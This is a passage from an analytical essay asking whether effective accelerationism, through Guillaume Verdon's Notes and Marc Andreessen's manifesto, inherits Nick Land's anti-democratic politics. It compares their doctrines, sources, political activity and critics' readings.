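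One can take this too far. Governments banned lead in petrol on the basis of a very simple model, that lead poisons people, and the rule worked. Verdon doesn't oppose all hierarchy, and he told Fridman that the best balance between central and local control lies somewhere in the middle. He pushes for decentralization because he thinks Silicon Valley and governments were leaning towards centralization.

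### What the Notes contain about government

None of this is an argument against elections, and the *Notes* don't mention elections or democracy. Verdon objects there to "technocratic control", which both parliaments and dictators can practise. The only regime he singles out is China's, in a remark about a "CCP-style panopticon" (a system in which the Communist Party can watch everybody).

Verdon is enthusiastic about government only in a footnote on network states. The investor Balaji Srinivasan proposed these as online communities that acquire territory and act as governments. Verdon imagines an "archipelago" of them with different systems of rule, which would compete for people and capital and gradually settle on several forms that work well.

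The footnote doesn't specify whether residents would vote. One network state could hold elections every year while another was ruled by its founder, and people could choose between them. Toscano (2026), in *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, describes Srinivasan's plan for the San Francisco Bay Area as "an apartheid network state". That description is polemical, and the plan isn't Verdon's. But the footnote relies on exit as neocameralism does, and has the same problem with residents who cannot easily leave.

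Ordinary elections have considerable advantages by Verdon's own standards. They regularly replace the people at the top, which is useful if those people are likely to become corrupt. He also told Fridman that a king who never died would be a problem, because the system would stop adapting.

### Verdon on politicians and power

Verdon comes closest to criticizing democracy when he talks about money. Fortune (2023) reported him saying that billionaires are a kind of "proof-of-stake voting". In a proof-of-stake cryptocurrency, people who put up more coins have more influence over which transactions the network accepts. Verdon means that people who invested well in the past have earned the right to invest more. He says politicians win elections because they "speak the best on TV", without any record of spending public money efficiently.

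He thinks elections are a poor way to pick investors. He concludes that he prefers capitalism to "giving all our money to the government", a preference most voters in most democracies would share. He doesn't propose giving billionaires extra votes for parliament. The comparison is still poor, because an investor can make a fortune from something that harms other people, and those people have no stake to vote with.

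His main fear about AI is concentrated power. He told Fridman that one of the biggest existential risks is a handful of companies and the government controlling AI together, and he called for a "separation of AI and state". He also complained that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would make everybody register their graphics processors, but its reporting rules applied only to developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters.

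Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) says Verdon wants artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to arrive quickly and stay outside the control of any single company or government. In March 2026 he debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who favours a more cautious "d/acc" that puts defence and decentralization first. According to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), they discussed surveillance, concentrated power and whether anybody can steer acceleration.

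Verdon wants elected governments to decide less, which is different from wanting to abolish them. The United States Constitution forbids Congress to establish a religion, even if most voters want one, and the country is still a democracy. The phrase "separation of AI and state" borrows from that tradition. Whether such a limit weakens democracy depends on how much it takes out of voters' control and whether they can change it. Effective accelerationists call general AI the greatest force multiplier in history. If they are right, and AI comes to run much of the economy and the army, keeping it away from elected governments would take far more out of voters' control than the separation of church and state does.

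### A licensing law

If an elected legislature required a licence to train any AI model above a certain size, and let an agency refuse one, effective accelerationists would have several reasons to object. Fewer groups would train large models, so the models would be less varied. The agency would be guessing at the effects of a technology that changes every few months. Large companies could afford the paperwork and might help write the rules, which Verdon suspects is why some of them ask for regulation. A bad government could also take control of AI through this one agency.

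These objections would all apply equally to a licence decreed by a dictator, whose subjects could not remove it by voting him out. An international treaty would be even worse than a national law on the variety argument, because a national law leaves other countries free to do without licences. Verdon could reply that an American law would affect every country because so much of the industry is in America.

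The premises don't settle what opponents should do next. They could campaign for repeal, or lobby for a veto like the one California's elected governor, Gavin Newsom, issued in 2024 against a bill that would have imposed safety rules on the largest AI models. They could seek a constitutional right to own and run AI, like the "Second Amendment for AI" in the title of Reason's interview. They could also move to another country or found a network state. All of these are compatible with democracy in the country they live in now, although a constitutional right would prevent an ordinary majority from passing licensing laws in the future.

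They could also decide that a legislature that could pass such a law should lose its power. Verdon doesn't recommend this, and his fear of concentrated power is a good reason against it, because somebody would have to take over that power. But he values government for how well it adapts and lets others adapt, and the *Notes* contain no principle that people are entitled to choose who governs them. If an unelected ruler protected free speech, left AI companies alone and let residents leave, the *Notes* seem to contain no objection to him except the risk that he or his successor would stop doing so.

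## Does effective accelerationism inherit Land's hostility to democracy?

Effective accelerationists could have inherited something from Land by taking his ideas, agreeing with him about democracy, or helping to bring about what he wanted. Any of these can be true without the others. Chemists learned distillation from alchemists but don't try to turn lead into gold. A movement whose members had never heard of Land could still weaken elected government in the way he hoped. Critics sometimes show that effective accelerationism took ideas from Land and conclude that it shares his politics, but that conclusion needs a separate argument.

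### What e/acc took from Land

Some of the ideas clearly came from Land. In a footnote to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon writes that seeing capitalism as a form of intelligence "was also something that Nick Land would emphasize". With "also", Verdon credits Land with having had the same thought earlier, but not necessarily with being his source. But Verdon also writes that e/acc aims to hasten the end point of civilization's adaptation, which he says is usually called "the technocapital singularity". That phrase comes from the opening of Land's *Meltdown*, and two people are unlikely to have invented it separately.

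The physicist Steve Hsu titled one chapter of his interview with Verdon, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, "Hyperstition vs AI Doom". Hyperstition is a CCRU word that Land defined, according to Compact, as "fictions that make themselves real". Verdon originally worried that gloomy predictions help produce a gloomy future, which is much the same idea without the CCRU's belief that such fictions arrive from the future.

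Land's ideas reached effective accelerationism (e/acc) indirectly. Matt Southey, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on Land, told Hsu that the word "accelerationism" went from Noys to the left accelerationists and then to Twitter, where its users split into factions before Verdon adopted it. Verdon's launch message in May 2022, quoted in The New Atlantis, described e/acc as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". That suggests e/acc grew out of people trading ideas online more than out of a school of Land's students.

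The other main evidence is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which credits Land with the term "techno-capital machine" and names him among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. But the list has 56 names, including Beff Jezos, bayeslord, Andy Warhol, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, the fictional character John Galt, and the economist Brad DeLong, who worked in Bill Clinton's Treasury. It also includes the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who helped write the Fascist manifesto of 1919. Andreessen adapts a passage from Marinetti's earlier Futurist manifesto, replacing "poetry" with "technology".

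Nobody could agree with everyone on Andreessen's list about politics. It includes Russell and DeLong as well as Land, so Land's name doesn't prove that Andreessen opposes democracy. The list does show that Andreessen was comfortable recommending Land's work eleven years after *The Dark Enlightenment*, which some readers will reasonably hold against him.

### Hayek, *Wired* and other shared sources

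Land and the effective accelerationists could also agree because they had read the same books. Andreessen calls the market "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence", then gives Hayek's argument that planners cannot gather the knowledge they need. Land admires Hayek too, and told Lê that in general outlook "Hayek is the guy" because he had such a good instinct for undesigned order.

Engineers in California could have learned to distrust central command from Hayek or from their local magazine, *Wired*. Its executive editor, Kevin Kelly, published *Out of Control*, a book about self-organizing systems, in 1994. Land reviewed the book around that time and, according to Compact, drew the lesson that "Top-down control is inhibition." Kelly and *Wired*'s co-founder Louis Rossetto are also on Andreessen's list.

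Distrust of planners is too common to be good evidence that e/acc got anything from Land. Its use of the unusual phrases "technocapital singularity" and "hyperstition" is much better evidence. Verdon's readiness to leave biology behind falls somewhere in between, because Land had borrowed that idea from Moravec, whom engineers were reading anyway. The idea of exit may also have come from elsewhere, since Balaji Srinivasan, who proposed the network state, drew directly on Hirschman in a 2013 talk to start-up founders.

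The *Notes* don't describe politicians as short-term tenants or elections as auctions, and they don't mention the Cathedral. These are distinctive parts of Land's case against democracy, so one would expect to find them if e/acc had inherited it.

Even without reading Land, effective accelerationists could have picked up some suspicion of voters from Hayek. He wanted strict limits on what majorities could do, and in 1981 he told the Chilean newspaper *El Mercurio* that he preferred a liberal dictator to a democratic government without liberalism.

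### Comparing the doctrines

| Subject | Land, *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012) | *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital as intelligence | Capital is becoming intelligent, and democracy slows it down | Capitalism is already a form of intelligence |
| Central control | Elected governments keep growing and hide the cost of bad choices | Planners know too little, and corruption at the top spreads downwards |
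| Exit | People should leave instead of voting | Network states should compete for members |
| Elections | They destroy civilization | No mention |
| Corporate state | Sympathetic to Yarvin's plan | No mention, though a network state could take this form |
| Race | Claims inherited differences and attacks the taboo on discussing them | No mention |
| Human replacement | Small elites redesign themselves until they are no longer human | Intelligence must leave biology to reach the stars |

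The *Notes* and *The Dark Enlightenment* are most alike on capital, planners and the future of the species. Land had reached similar views on all three by 1994, when he hardly wrote about democracy. The two texts differ most on elections, the corporate state and race, which take up most of the 2012 essay. The *Notes* are therefore much closer to *Meltdown* than to *The Dark Enlightenment*.

A blank in the table is only weak evidence of disagreement, because the *Notes* are a short list of points about physics and markets, and many people who firmly believe in democracy could write such a list without mentioning elections.

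Land and Verdon are also both optimistic about what intelligent machines will want. Many AI safety researchers accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an extremely intelligent AI could have any goals, including terrible ones. According to Southey, Land rejects this and expects greater intelligence to bring better values, because he thinks there are no final goals, only means to further means. Southey says almost nobody else defends this view. Verdon finds similar reassurance in evolution, which he expects to favour conscious machines over unconscious ones. If either is right, democratic control of AI would be less necessary, but that gives no reason to abolish elections.

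### Andreessen on democracy

Andreessen's manifesto discusses politics much more than the *Notes* do. It isn't an official e/acc text, but Andreessen has identified with the movement and puts its two founders at the top of his list. He writes that "Technologically strong liberal democracies safeguard liberty and peace", worries that weak ones will lose to autocracies, and names authoritarianism among his enemies. He sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects vulnerable people, although he rejects a universal basic income. He also says technology doesn't care about anybody's race. Land's 2012 essay contradicts nearly all of these positions.

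In one passage, Andreessen does sound like Yarvin. He attacks the "ivory tower" and its experts, who he says are "unelected, and unaccountable" and never suffer the consequences of their mistakes. Yarvin would call these people the Cathedral. But it is strange to complain that experts are unelected without thinking that elections give people some right to rule. Andreessen's complaint would support giving voters more power, whereas Yarvin would give control of the state to shareholders.

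Andreessen's praise of democracy is harder to reconcile with his view of AI regulation. He writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die for lack of AI "is a form of murder". By that reasoning, a legislature that voted by a large majority to slow AI down would be voting for something like murder, and most people think there are things no majority may do. He doesn't say what should happen after such a vote. Perhaps he would just campaign for a different legislature. But he praises democracies for being strong and keeping the peace, and he never says that the public is entitled to decide how fast AI develops.

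### Elections since 2024

In *The no-human future*, Lê (2026) reports that tech figures close to e/acc strongly supported Donald Trump in 2024, and he thinks their donations and memes helped return Trump to office. Trump then announced the Stargate Project, a venture including OpenAI and SoftBank that aimed to invest up to $500 billion in AI by 2029. Sobchak describes Andreessen as an official adviser to the White House. In August 2025, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

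All of this is voice, which Land had told his readers to give up. People who spend $100 million on elections evidently think elections matter. They also have far more influence than an ordinary voter, which is a serious problem, but one American democracy had long before e/acc.

Trump's record gives critics a better argument. He had tried to overturn his defeat in 2020, so people who backed him in 2024 either didn't believe that or thought other things mattered more. His supporters can point out that he won the 2024 election with more votes than his opponent. This rebuts the claim that they bypassed the voters, but not the complaint about 2020.

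### Could e/acc serve Land's ends anyway?

Land cares little about what his allies want. He told Lê about some communists who hope to speed up capitalism because they expect it to make human labour unnecessary and leave everyone free. Land thinks they are probably wrong about where the process leads, but if they recommend acceleration, he said, "then I'm your brother". He also told Lê that AI safety and anti-capitalism are closely analogous and may be the same thing. On this view, effective accelerationists could all be sincere democrats and still serve Land's aims, as long as they stopped governments from slowing AI.

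If e/acc got everything it lobbies for, Americans would still elect a president and Congress, and most of the complaints in Land's 2012 essay would still apply. Elections would lose their importance only if AI came to run much of the country and the public had no means of controlling it. Land expects capital to escape everybody's control in the end, but he has never shown that it will. Verdon expects many competing groups to own powerful AI, which would spread power out. The claim that e/acc will have the effect Land wanted therefore depends on accepting Land's forecast over Verdon's, and there is little evidence for either.

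### What the critics make of it

The journalist Ali Breland, writing in Mother Jones, treats Land as the first of e/acc's forerunners and describes his turn against democracy and towards "hyper-racism", Land's word for a future in which talented people marry each other, and later edit their genes, until they form a separate population. Breland is right that Land is a forerunner of e/acc. But Breland himself says that Land's turn came after he left the CCRU, and the ideas that e/acc took from Land are mostly older than that. Breland also says that e/acc offers no measure of a better world, but Verdon uses energy as one, though it may be a bad one.

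E/acc's supporters give other accounts of its origins. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, Lonsdale says that Verdon started it to counter people who oppose growth or expect AI to end in disaster. In *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, Andreessen and Ellis (2025) look for its roots in thermodynamics. Both accounts are compatible with Land's influence, since a movement that opposes these people and draws on thermodynamics can also draw on his philosophy.

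The journalist Gil Durán makes a broader charge. In *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'*, he told Hendrix (2026) that his book *The Nerd Reich* is about billionaires who "believe it is their destiny to end democracy" with the help of cryptocurrency and AI. He says he tells much of the story in their own words, which is the right kind of evidence for what those billionaires believe but weak evidence about everyone who put "e/acc" in a Twitter profile. The movement's most obvious link to his subject is Verdon's footnote on network states. Verdon would reply that he fears concentrated power as much as Durán does, though he is concerned about large companies and the government and has a fairly favorable view of billionaires.

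Other critics think e/acc misunderstood Land. In *Effective Accelerationism*, a 2023 episode of the podcast Acid Horizon, the writer Mattie Colquhoun and the hosts argue that Andreessen's manifesto gets its own influences wrong. Lê agrees, and contrasts Land's accelerationism, which he describes as an "ecstatic philosophy of human extinction", with Andreessen's claim that the techno-capital machine "works for us". Southey also says e/acc differs from Land in wanting to benefit humans.

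This fits Andreessen very well. He defines Land's machine as an engine of "growth, and abundance", which makes the Land of *Meltdown* sound like an advocate of consumer prosperity. It fits Verdon less well, because the *Notes* accept that minds may leave human bodies behind. Andreessen could also reply that he understood Land and disagreed, since his insistence that the machine is "not anti-human" reads like an answer to somebody who thought it was. In any case, a mistake about human extinction is not evidence of a person's views on democracy, because someone could hope that AI will make everyone rich and still want to abolish parliament.

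Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, gives the simplest explanation. She argues in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that e/acc is a thin philosophical cover for the industry's ordinary wish to make money. She notes that these philosophies always seem to suit people who are getting rich, and asks where to find the billionaires who adopted new beliefs and concluded that their wealth was indefensible. She also points out that Andreessen published his manifesto while legislators were considering new rules for AI and after his firm's cryptocurrency investments had damaged its reputation.

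Andreessen's manifesto contains a sort of reply. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates, and concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic". But 2% of an enormous sum is still a strong reason to oppose a regulation. A fairer defense is that he also attacks monopolies and companies that capture their regulators, and that a belief isn't false because it is profitable. White's explanation is most useful when principle and profit conflict. For example, Verdon's slogan, "separation of AI and state", would seem to rule out an AI investor advising the White House if applied strictly. Andreessen never adopted the slogan, but self-interest explains his advisory role much more easily than hostility to government does.

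White also mentions Land's "hyper-racism" in a footnote, but her main explanation does not depend on him. Investors who expected to profit from AI would have opposed regulation in 2024 even if Land had never written *Meltdown*.

### Land on his influence

Land's own comments don't settle how much he influenced the technology industry. When Compact asked in 2025 whether he was as influential there as people said, he replied that he had "no idea" and wasn't in regular contact with anyone in the industry. He then said that the question had things backwards, because he hadn't given Silicon Valley the idea and the process he described in the 1990s was always going to produce something like its AI. This is consistent with his philosophy, but it would also let him claim to have been right without claiming any influence.

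The industry has since taken more interest in Land. In October 2025, *Monitoring the Situation #3*, a podcast episode from Andreessen's firm, spent part of its running time on the question "Who Is Nick Land?" and billed him as Silicon Valley's favourite philosopher of the Dark Enlightenment (Dell, Boyle and colleagues, 2025). In early 2026 he visited the San Francisco Bay Area. Hsu, who attended his public lecture there, says some Silicon Valley billionaires had brought him over for the lecture and a series of meetings.

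Flying Land in suggests that his hosts find him interesting, but it doesn't show which of his ideas they accept. Hsu thinks that Land has become a symbol of acceleration in Silicon Valley, and that most people there haven't noticed his stranger beliefs about receiving information from the future. Land and some of e/acc's best-known supporters do now both support Donald Trump. In *Nick Land*, a profile for Blaze Media's magazine, Patrick Casey calls Land a "diehard Trump supporter".

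Land doesn't name effective accelerationism in his published remarks to Compact or Sobchak, or in his discussion of capitalism and politics with Lê. His comment about the communists suggests he would welcome the movement's help, but he probably wouldn't share its optimism. Andreessen writes that "growth is progress", whereas Land told Sobchak in October 2025 that "The acceleration isn't progress", and described it as entropy with speed attached.
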